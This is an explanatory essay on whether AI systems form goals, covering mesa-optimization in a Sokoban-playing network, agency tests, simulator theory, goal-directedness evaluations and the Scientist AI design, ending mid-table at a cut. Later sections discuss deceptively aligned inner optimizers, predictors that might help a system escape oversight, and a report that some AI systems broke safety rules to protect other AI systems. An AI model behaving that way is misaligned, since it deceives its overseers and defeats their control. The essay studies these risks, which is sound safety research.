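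Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about retargeting people. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human's search, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it possible, since people already take on all sorts of jobs and work out how to do them. But the result would be quite unlike a normal person, because most people rely on habit most of the time and don't pursue one goal single-mindedly.

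Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to show how a search can depend on goal-specific heuristics. Stockfish's search would still run if someone changed its goal from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible. But its methods for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames all concern winning, so it would need new ones to be as good at keeping pawns as it is at winning. Retargeting could therefore succeed and still leave a much weaker system.

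Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, reopened the dispute. A defender of Wentworth's view argued that these models seem to gain much of their ability by generating many attempts and rejecting the bad ones, and that anyone can redirect them by changing the prompt or the standard for judging attempts. Shah replied that he had always expected models to do better with more time to think, and that this was very different from having an explicit internal goal that someone could replace. He seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform the world would have such a goal, and was uncertain about later superintelligence. If prompts could still redirect even a superintelligence, he would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem.

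A reasoning model already performs general-purpose search by Wentworth's 2022 definition if it can turn a wide range of requests into working plans. But the task comes from the prompt, which doesn't show why the model takes it on, or whether the model would drop it for something else in an unusual situation.

### Does the Sokoban network have a goal to replace?

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) present the Sokoban network as a model organism of mesa-optimization, a simple case for studying something that might matter more in larger systems. They say the network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They had already traced how it builds and selects routes, so the remaining question is whether it has an objective.

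Eight of the network's 96 channels mainly mark where the targets are, though some also mark boxes or the player. But the researchers did not find a separate component that scores finished plans. Instead, the activation in a path channel both records a planned push and indicates how promising that push looks. In conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as "sort of a value function".

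This standard differs from the training reward. The reward penalises every step, but the network favours whichever route connects first or most strongly, even if it is longer. In ordinary levels that route is usually the shortest, so training did little to distinguish the two preferences. The researchers treat the difference as a harmless mismatch between the learned objective and the reward. It could also be a flaw in how the network searches for short routes, and their tests don't show which explanation is right.

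The network also estimates how much reward it will earn. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does this by counting the active squares in the path channels, which would make the estimate sensitive to route length. Training uses the estimate, but the network does not need it to choose moves. The network may therefore contain information about how longer routes reduce reward without using it to choose a route.

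Moving a target in the picture easily changes the network's destination, but changing the destination by editing the network's activations has proved much harder. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target the network would fill next, then edited the activations to indicate a different one. The network's actions changed accordingly in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% by a more generous count. Edits to the direction of a box had worked far more often. However, the target probe was also much less accurate than the box probe, scoring 54% against 86% on a measure of prediction quality, and the edits covered only the target's current square, which may have left contradictory information elsewhere. The failure therefore does not prove that the network lacks a replaceable subgoal. Bush and colleagues did steer a similar network, but they edited its planned route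 rather than its goal.

This design gives some support to each side of the dispute. The kernels that extend a route encode how boxes move and could help deliver a box to almost any square. That fits Wentworth's claim that much of a search depends on the environment rather than the goal. But information about targets reaches the path channels in several ways, including directly from the picture, so there is no obvious single place to insert a new goal. The network also resists edits that would trap a box against a wall. Trapping a box is a mistake only because boxes have to reach their targets, so this resistance is closer to the goal-specific heuristics Shah expects.

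Replacing one target square with another would also be a small change, because the task would still be to put boxes on targets. A stronger test would give the network a different kind of task, such as keeping boxes off the targets. The planner in the two-room experiment switched from pursuit to escape when researchers reversed the sign of its cost function, but the Sokoban network has no separate cost function. Reversing the signals it receives from targets might only stop it from building routes, since it would have nowhere else to send the boxes.

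## What is the difference between representing consequences and being moved by them?

Two people can foresee the same outcome even if only one of them is trying to bring it about. Similarly, a network might use its forecast of an outcome to guide its actions towards that outcome, or only to make its predictions more accurate. Philosophers have debated this distinction in humans for nearly three centuries, and some recent versions of it include tests for machines.

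### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

David Hume argued that reason alone can't motivate anyone to act. As The Philosophers' Magazine explains his theory, a person's passions supply the ends and reason works out how to reach them. Scholars still argue about exactly what Hume meant, according to *Hume's Moral Philosophy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the basic picture fits the warehouse robot, whose forecasts gave it no basis for choosing between the routes until it had an objective.

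In 1957 Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man's list doesn't match what he bought, he made a mistake in shopping, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because a belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is for the world to match it.

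In 1987, Michael Smith restated the idea in terms of what beliefs and desires do. When a person sees that a door is open, a belief that it is shut tends to disappear, while a desire for it to be shut tends to persist and disposes the person to shut it. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Smith add that a desire disposes someone to act in certain ways given certain beliefs, so a person who thinks the door is locked open may do nothing. Smith used this account to defend Hume, arguing that anyone with a motivating reason has a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and that this state is a desire. Since the account concerns dispositions rather than feelings, researchers can look for the same dispositions in a machine.

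Levine shows that a belief and a goal can have the same mathematical form. Suppose a creature's probability distribution puts 99% on being warm and 1% on being cold. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability, which is 0.01 for warmth and 4.6 for cold. A creature that finds itself cold should revise the 99% if the distribution is a belief, but keep it and put on a coat if the distribution is a goal. Levine therefore describes a goal as a prediction that the agent works to make true. A creature whose only goal was to make its ordinary predictions come true would look for the most predictable place it could find, such as a dark, quiet room.

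Frost (2012) calls direction of fit a hopeless idea because it assumes a symmetry between knowing and acting that doesn't exist. Other critics think one state can have both directions, as when the belief that an act is cruel moves someone to stop it. The Sokoban network's path channels look like a mechanical example. The activation for a push works like a desire because it helps cause the push, and like a belief because a wall in the way suppresses it. But the two roles concern different facts, since the network drops a plan when the route is blocked, not merely because the push hasn't happened yet. So a network can have states with both roles even if nobody can find separate parts for beliefs and desires.

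### How a representation comes to cause behaviour

Fred Dretske asked how the content of a mental state could affect behaviour if physical events in the brain already trigger every movement. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect.

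Learning can supply structuring causes. Suppose a young bird has a brain state that responds to stripes, and striped caterpillars make the bird ill. After a few bad meals, the state starts to trigger avoidance. It does so because it indicated stripes when eating striped caterpillars made the bird ill. On Dretske's account, the state's content therefore helps to explain what the bird does. The bird can also make mistakes, such as avoiding a harmless caterpillar painted with stripes. Critics reply that facts about meaning aren't the real structuring causes, which in this example might just be the bird's earlier encounters with striped caterpillars.

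Training a network resembles the bird's learning. Othello-GPT's encoding of the board affects its outputs because training strengthened connections that improved its predictions. The encoding therefore causes behaviour partly because of what it represents. But training never rewarded the network for how a move affected the game.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses this difference to decide which systems are agents. Supervised learning, which trains a system to match given answers, and reinforcement learning both satisfy Dretske's criteria, because they produce systems that respond selectively to their inputs. Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because it is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs. A Sokoban push that brings no immediate reward can become more likely because it leads to a position where the player can get one.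 The trained system can therefore exploit the effects of its outputs on what it encounters next. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin distinguishes several forms of agency. He argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form, and that those that search forward with a model of their environment come closer to acting for reasons.

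Butlin's criterion depends on how a system learned, so it gives awkward results in some cases. The grandmaster-level chess network that plays without search was trained by supervised learning to predict Stockfish's scores. It would apparently not count as an agent, although it is better at playing to win than most systems that would. One explanation is that it inherited its sensitivity to consequences from Stockfish's searches. That explains where the skill came from, but anyone dealing with an unfamiliar system also needs to know how it will behave if its circumstances change.

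### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that systems good at predicting converge on similar predictions, but systems good at steering may steer toward different outcomes.

Their argument begins with how to score a forecast. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. If a system's reward is the probability it gave to whatever happened, announcing 100% earns 0.8 on average, while an honest 80% earns only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The system therefore learns to exaggerate. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, announcing p earns an average of

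0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 0.8. The logarithm also gives the same total whether someone asks about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or one after the other. Developers train language models with this rule. Since there is one reality to predict, systems with the same information tend towards the same forecasts as they improve. Whatever technology a forecaster uses, if it is good at predicting the view from a window, it won't expect a plaid sky.

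Skill at steering towards an outcome doesn't determine which outcome a system pursues. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. More data and computing power will often correct a system's mistaken predictions without anyone working on them individually, but they don't bring its goals closer to the ones people want. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, it implies that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, which ranks outcomes and how much they matter. Accuracy constrains the beliefs but not the utility function. Aesop's fox decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour, so its failure to get them distorts its prediction of how they taste. If it later refuses the same grapes when they are cheap, it loses out.

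Predictors can be expected to converge only on predictions that someone checks. Two models could fit the hospital's records equally well and still disagree about what would happen if every patient received the drug. A planner relies on these untested predictions, so two planners with the same goal and records could act differently.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of the book, objects that defining intelligence to include steering assumes the conclusion, because every sufficiently intelligent system is then by definition an agent that shapes the world. The review points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps predicts traffic but can't clear it. It argues that steering also requires feedback, memory, persistent goals and some means of acting, and that language models have none of these until engineers add them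 using conventional, interpretable software.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two replies in the supplement. The first is that others may define intelligence differently, but readers should take "artificial intelligence" in the book to mean "artificial prediction and steering". They compare intelligence to an engine, which people identify by the work it does rather than by its parts. The second, more substantial reply is that very good prediction itself requires steering, for instance to design experiments. The review answers that this only shows that systems unable to steer will fail at some predictions.

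The first reply answers the charge of circularity, but it limits what the definition can prove. If "intelligence" means prediction plus steering, a superb predictor with no goal isn't intelligent in that sense, and whether developers can build one remains an open question. The supplement's own examples show that prediction and steering can be separated, since it illustrates prediction with the stock market and steering with Stockfish. The review's account of the technology is weaker. Engineers do write the scaffold around a language model, but the model often produces the plan, and the Sokoban network shows that training can produce planning that nobody programmed.

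### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Testing for agency in this way doesn't require finding a desire inside the system.

Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

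0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. Now suppose the ice gets so slippery that the mouse moves in its chosen direction only a quarter of the time. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change should choose left to end up on the right. A mouse that does so is choosing its direction for where it leads.

A second experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The researchers make the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. If it then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a means to cheese. But it still has a reason to respond to changes in how its position affects that chance, because it values cheese for its own sake.

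A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it won't grow if the pipe gets wider. A thermostat also fails, because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it keeps switching the cooler on as the room gets colder. The thermostat and its designers, considered as one system, pass the test, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues say most systems trained by reinforcement learning are similar, in that the training process adapts to a change in what actions do, but the finished policy usually doesn't.

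The test therefore identifies something narrower than planning. If someone swapped the Sokoban network's left and right controls after training, it would probably still plan good routes but walk into walls when it tried to follow them. The warehouse robot would pass the test as long as it could update its world model. A commenter on the forum version of *Discovering Agents* suggested that "consequentialist" would be a better word than "agent" for what the definition describes.

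A chess player and a commentator both foresee that White, the player's side, will mate with the rook in two moves. Suppose the organisers announce that giving checkmate now loses the game. The player abandons the mate, and the commentator stops forecasting it, but only because the player's choice has changed. To test whether the commentator is also moved by consequences, we have to change the effects of the commentary. Suppose Black can now hear it and could still escape. A commentator who wants White to win will go quiet, while one who wants Black to win will describe the threat loudly. One who cares only about accuracy may change the forecast, because Black now has a warning, but won't choose words to help either side.

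Even this neutral commentator would stop talking if the microphone failed, because the commentator talks to inform viewers. The commentator is therefore an agent with respect to the audience but not with respect to the result of the game. Asking which outcomes a system adapts its actions to is often more useful than asking whether it is an agent.

### The model and the characters it writes

Suppose a language model is continuing a story in which a thief has hidden a ring in a piano. A detective asks where the ring is, and the model predicts that the thief will say the gardener took it. To predict this well, the model needs some representation of what the lie would achieve.

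In the 2022 forum essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued against treating a model like this as an agent with the thief's goals. On this view, a model trained to predict text is a simulator. By repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text, it produces characters and events, which janus calls simulacra. The simulator is like the laws of physics, which govern how a burglar's body moves, while the goal of stealing belongs to the burglar. A good enough simulator can produce characters with any goals, so we can infer little about the simulator from the goals of one character.

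The adaptation test supports this separation up to a point. If we edit the story so that the detective always disbelieves the thief, the likely next line might become a sarcastic "It's in the piano, of course". The thief's words adapt to their effects within the story, so the thief passes the test. The model's output also changes, but it does so in the same way as the commentator's forecast, because a different line has become more likely.

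To test the model, we would have to change what its output does in the real world, for example by connecting it to a program that deletes a file whenever it writes the word "piano". The test is only fair if the model can learn about the change. If we mention the program in the prompt, we also change the text the model is continuing, and it may just predict how a character who knew about the program would speak. We could instead let the model learn from the effects during training, which reinforcement learning can allow but consequence-invariant training rules out by design. So whether a language model is moved by consequences depends on its training, just as the answer for the thermostat depends on whether we count its designers.

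One might object that the model itself must do the thief's scheming, since nothing else is there to do it. Arbital makes this point about imitating a person's planning. It is compatible with the simulator view, in which the model does the computation but the aim comes from the text, so a new prompt can replace the thief with a priest. A person who schemes, by contrast, usually keeps the same aims from one conversation to the next. It is less clear how far this picture applies to current assistants, because developers train them further after they learn to predict text.

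### When a prediction is also an action

The separation between model and character protects people only while the character's words are not acted on in the real world. Suppose a developer connects the model to a real mailbox and writes a prompt that describes real people accurately. If the model predicts what a schemer would write, the program sends it, and a lie that would work on the person described also works on the real recipient. If the developer adds that the recipient distrusts email, the model may write a different message. The model and the mailbox together can therefore pass the adaptation test, even if the model alone is only predicting. The distinction still helps to forecast what the model will do with another prompt.

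Kenton and colleagues analyse a less obvious case. Some critics worry that recommendation systems push people towards extreme views because such views make people easier to predict. One proposed remedy, meant to remove this incentive, was to have the system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. But developers usually build such a model from records of past clicks. If the records include people who became more extreme after seeing certain posts and then clicked more, the predictions will favour those posts. Had people reacted differently, both the predictions and the recommendations would have been different. The system therefore adapts to how it changes people's opinions, although it optimises only a prediction. A user model built in another way might avoid this.

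Whether a variable counts as a decision, or as something an agent values, also depends on which other variables are in the analysis, as Kenton and colleagues point out. We may find no agent if we analyze the click predictor alone, but find one if we include the program that chooses the posts. Both findings can be correct, so the whole system may be moved by consequences even if one of its components only predicts.

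Forecasts that can affect the outcomes they predict also weaken the claim that good predictors converge. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. A forecast that the bank would survive might also have come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast to make.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how fully models use their capabilities towards a given goal. Suppose a model can compare the heights of blocks and stack them but, when asked to build the tallest possible tower, builds a shorter one than those skills allow. The shortfall suggests that it pursues the goal only weakly. The evaluation found that goal-directedness in this sense differs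 from performance and carries over between tasks.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another protocol, FIT-Eval, which scores how stable a system's purpose is. A system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and one at level 2 keeps its goal within a single context. But a system can be moved by consequences without having a stable purpose. The planner in the two-room experiment chose every action for its predicted result, yet the researchers could reverse its goal with a minus sign.

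Behaviour can also support a distinction between belief and preference. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single number from a model's outputs and interpret it as a degree of belief. They find that for highly capable models, this number predicts answers to new prompts well. They also offer ways to test whether a model follows the payoffs it is told to use. If its inferred belief stays the same while its choices change with the payoffs, it is keeping belief and preference separate, as Hume would expect. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that when such descriptions are useful, their usefulness is at least good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. The paper also notes that a language model may answer inconsistently when the prompt or the user changes, which is a reason for doubt.

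Other researchers study the model's internals as well as its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. They summarise the case against relying on behaviour alone, including the argument in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that behavioural measures work poorly with vague goals, uncertainty and multiple agents. For example, an agent with a faulty map may take a wrong turn while trying to reach the goal.

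To check for this, the researchers trained a probe to recover the model's map of the maze from its activations. Only about 70% of the map's squares were correct, but it usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the recovered map, which suggests that many errors came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the recovered map explained the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real maze did (82.5% versus 86.9%), so it is at best a rough picture of what the model was using. Editing the activations at a single layer didn't change the model's moves, and the study doesn't settle whether the map causes them.

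The same model sometimes pursued keys that its task did not require. When a maze contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one held a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A behavioural test could not easily distinguish this association from a small goal of collecting keys.

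Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, provide better causal evidence, using steps of a programming task as the goals. They look for a state that forms before the model acts, can lead to the same result by different means, and lasts while the model acts. In Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B they found 122 attention heads whose combined output fits this description. When they added this output to a separate run of the model and asked what operation was under way, the model correctly described the coming step over 90% of the time, three tokens before writing it. When they moved the output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same step in C++ in up to 96% of cases.

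The model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with the code written so far, and works on what remains. It doesn't seem to hold on to its goal the way a person might. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the instructions, the model switched to the substituted step about 94% of the time. This fits the simulator view's claim that the goal comes from the text, and it means anyone who can edit the instructions can change the goal.

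These encodings guide what the model does, which a probe alone could not establish. But each one specifies an operation to write, such as a check for palindromes, and the model could write it without predicting how the finished program would affect anyone. The researchers also looked for persistence when unexpected obstacles arose, since a system moved by consequences should find another way to the same result. Models of the size they studied did not do this reliably.

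## Can training on prediction alone produce goals?

A system that is never rewarded in training for the effects of its outputs has no obvious reason to prefer some effects over others. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers at his nonprofit, LawZero, have proposed a design based on this idea, called Scientist AI. Its guiding idea, as *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes it, is that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome over another. The core of the design is a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements, and a scaffold around it determines how those probabilities are used.

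### Claims as evidence

A language model that learns to continue text also learns to repeat the falsehoods in it. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose rewriting the training data before training the predictor on it. If the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the dataset records only that the website stated this in 2025. The dataset presents direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as something that someone said.

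The predictor then has to work out whether each claim is true. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. Suppose the predictor would otherwise put the chance that the product is safe at 90%. If companies with safe products say so 99% of the time, and companies with unsafe products say so 80% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

P(safe | company says so) = (0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.92

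The company's statement therefore adds only about two percentage points. A user can ask the predictor whether the product is safe or what the company would say about it, and the answers differ.

The training target is the probability that Bayes' rule would give each statement, based on the whole dataset and a broad prior that favours simple explanations. The training loss must reach its minimum only at these probabilities. Nobody can compute them exactly, so a real predictor will only approximate them. But they depend only on the prior and the data, so the target includes no preference about what happens after someone reads an answer.

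### Training that ignores effects

Consequence-invariant training rules out rewards for real-world results. It also rules out less obvious kinds of selection, such as saving several versions of a predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts did best in use. It still allows the predictor to learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and it allows developers to record those effects later and include them in the dataset for a new predictor.

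Bengio and colleagues express part of this requirement as a symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them should not change how training treats a predictor. In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and the published forecast sets the chance that it moves right to anywhere from 25% to 75%. Every forecast in that range comes true, so all of them are equally accurate. To steer the marker to position 3 from everywhere, a predictor would have to make a move to the right more likely than a move to the left at both 1 and −1. The symmetry rules this out, because a predictor that makes right more likely at 1 must make left more likely by the same amount at −1.

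The protection has gaps. The symmetry doesn't rule out steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. A partly trained predictor also usually lacks the symmetry of the ideal Bayesian probabilities, so the requirement applies to the training process. Bengio and colleagues admit that outsiders would find this requirement difficult to check.

### The safety bound

Even if the target is safe, training might stop at a dangerous approximation to it. To analyse this risk, developers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. The scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the odds of that event, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if the answers that pass this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the event by more than a chosen threshold, compared with never answering.

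The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell and C_bad both refer to groups of predictors with nearly the same training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a group. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If R_shell is one in a thousand, the same C_bad gives a limit of 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

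The proof takes a few lines. After training, the dangerous fraction of every group is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all groups can't be higher. The difficult part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

### Are the two terms small?

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be

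(10⁻²)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

As they point out, this figure only illustrates the scale, because the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is also unlikely, because a network uses the same weights in every conversation. If it fails to detect slow manipulation of one user, it will probably fail to detect it with others. If one predictor in a million had that flaw, R_shell would be at least about one in a million, however many users there were. Such a predictor would count as dangerous even without a goal, since the definition depends only on harm.

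An appendix to the paper gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose a predictor answers a million queries, of which 10,000 are relevant to the harm, and its errors are equally likely to point in any direction in the space of possible answers. On average, 1% of its total squared error falls on the relevant queries. If the harm requires at least 2% to fall on them, the chance of this is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹ by the paper's formula. But real errors may be more likely to point in some directions than others, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the protection can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

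They say they have argued for a small R_shell but not formally established it for any specific threat. Measuring R_shell directly would be hard. A network with random weights almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so researchers could sample random networks for a very long time without finding any in the low-loss groups that matter most.

C_bad may be small because training has no signal that points towards harm. But training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident. For instance, it rewards good models of people, including manipulative people, and networks with such models might be more likely to contain something dangerous.

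A simpler guarantee needs neither term. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal Bayesian probabilities, and the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses those probabilities. This result assumes that the ideal probabilities would keep the system safe, which they might not if the data contained too little information about the danger.

### Imitators that stay human

Existing language models do not meet these requirements, since their first stage of training teaches them to imitate text. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would accept extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very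 poorly, which training discourages.

One weakness of this argument is that the training data contain no examples of people who could take over the world, so they provide little evidence about what such people would do. This matters less if the imitator's abilities stay close to human ones, because it would not get the opportunity either. The argument also covers only a pure imitator. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn that keeping a reinforcement-learning agent close to a purely predictive model may not control it reliably.

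Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that imitators are dangerous. Most involve some part of the network taking over the rest, and several also apply to other kinds of predictor.

### Does good prediction require steering?

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts, because good prediction can require experiments. An experimenter may discover halfway through building the apparatus that it needs stronger magnets, and have to change the plan. The two also argue that even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering.

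*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* replies that a system can use probabilities to design experiments, without reinforcement learning. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and a detector will flash with probability 0.9 if one is true and 0.1 if the other is. On average, running the experiment provides

log 2 + 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 ≈ 0.37 nats

of information about which theory is right. If both theories gave the flash a probability of 0.5, the experiment would provide none. An ordinary program can calculate these scores from the predictor's outputs and recommend the first experiment, and people can decide whether to run it.

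This moves the steering into code that people can inspect, but does not remove it. A forum commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that the difference between a predictor and an agent can be very small, since a network that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its outputs as moves. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent, and claim only that the predictor isn't one.

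The choice of what to think about is harder to move into ordinary code. Scientist AI includes a learned component that suggests which considerations are relevant to a question. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that such a component would have accuracy as its goal and might seize control of the world's resources to achieve it.

Cohen and Hutter reply that such a component would need to predict the effects of its choices. Every effect it has observed took place inside the computation that produces a prediction, so a model limited to that computation explains all of its observations and is simpler than one that also covers effects on the outside world. Extensive knowledge of the Earth would not be enough, because the component would also have to predict what would happen if its computer did something it had never done. This reply is convincing for a search that ends with each answer, but weaker for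 a system that directs experiments for months, because the effects of that system's choices reach the outside world and come back as data.

### Could an inner optimizer arise?

Training could also produce a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer, which predicts well only to avoid being modified. Hubinger and colleagues' examples of deceptive alignment involve reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter consider what deceptive alignment would require in an imitator.

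If a network trained to imitate people contained a deceptive part, some other part would still have to compute what a person would do, or the imitation would fail. The deceptive part would only control whether that answer was passed on. During training it would always pass the answer on, which a fixed connection could also do. Training would therefore tend to repurpose its weights to make predictions more accurate, for example by spotting exceptions. The deceptive part could not prevent this, because its only alternative would be to make the answer worse, and training would then change it more.

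Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design. If the same weights both imitate people and decide whether to imitate them, training can't simply replace the function that decides. They still expect that function to degrade, much as a network that had learned to recognise both pictures and music would lose its ability to recognise music if it then trained only on pictures.

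Bengio and colleagues rely on their bound instead, because it applies to dangerous predictors whether or not they contain an inner optimizer. Their predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out. It can explain its answers through statements whose probabilities people can check, but the researchers concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in language.

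Base language models learn from prediction to plan ahead. For example, they choose "an" to fit a later word. This planning concerns the text itself, and nobody has shown that it develops into a goal about the world.

A goal could also enter through the Bayesian target, though this possibility is stranger. In 2016, the researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a powerful predictor might assign significant probability to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are generating its data. These beings might supply accurate data for years, then insert a well-timed error that serves their ends. A predictor that assigned this hypothesis a high enough probability would reproduce the error.

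Cohen and Hutter reply that this hypothesis has to describe the beings as well as how they choose a world to imitate. A rival hypothesis could describe the same way of choosing and leave out the beings. If the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description, 20 extra bits would make the hypothesis with the beings about a million times less likely than its rival. Nobody has calculated the real difference. Bengio and colleagues add that if the evidence did support a hidden schemer, an honest predictor would also predict the harm the schemer might do, which would make the guardrail stricter.

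### Would a predictor copy human drives?

People's writing expresses loyalty, a desire for status and fear of death, and a model trained to predict that writing may learn to imitate them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that an AI could become dangerous by combining human self-preservation with the ability to run many copies of itself and share information quickly. Lu and Bengio suggest that imitation could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, although doing so does not help with the user's task. This behavior is only weak evidence about the effects of prediction alone, because developers usually train such systems with reinforcement learning as well.

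On the simulator view, these drives belong to the characters in the text, not to the model. Cohen and Hutter make a related point about planning. To predict a factory manager's emails, a network may need a routine that takes the manager's goal and options and returns a plan for getting computers built, but nothing in the network carries out the plan.

Cohen and Hutter also consider whether an imitator might plan more ruthlessly than the people it imitates. David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested in 2019 that "do this as well as possible" might be a simpler rule to learn than "do this as a person would". Cohen and Hutter answer that the rule has to fit the whole dataset, and people never plan by taking over the world first. In another scenario, from the writer Gwern Branwen, a model comes to treat its own situation as a story about a superintelligence that takes over. But an imitator of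 human writers would continue the story as they would, and they don't know a plan that would work.

These replies do not rule out the danger described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Michael Cohen is an author of both papers. An imitator could copy ordinary selfishness without trying to conquer the world. The harm would depend on how far its abilities exceed those of the people it imitates.

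Scientist AI is also meant to avoid copying the selfishness. If someone writes "I don't want to die", the dataset records that a person said so, and the predictor can learn that people fear death without writing as if it feared death itself. But most writing outside science consists of claims, with few confirmed facts to learn from, so a predictor asked what is true might answer with whatever people usually say.

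Training counters this by making the predictor treat a claim's truth as one possible explanation for why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to favor true explanations because one fact can account for statements by many different people, but they treat this as an assumption that needs testing. They also expect a good predictor to retain the information needed to predict the next word of a text. Someone could use that information to rebuild an imitator that writes one word at a time, and the imitator might again have the drives of the people it imitates.

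### Forecasts that change the outcome

When a forecast of a bank run affects whether the run happens, rewarding accuracy can have side effects. Suppose that a published forecast below 50% keeps most depositors calm and makes the true chance 5%, while a forecast of 50% or higher leads many to withdraw their money and makes it 70%. For a published forecast p and a resulting true chance q, the expected log loss is

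−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.40 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.61 |

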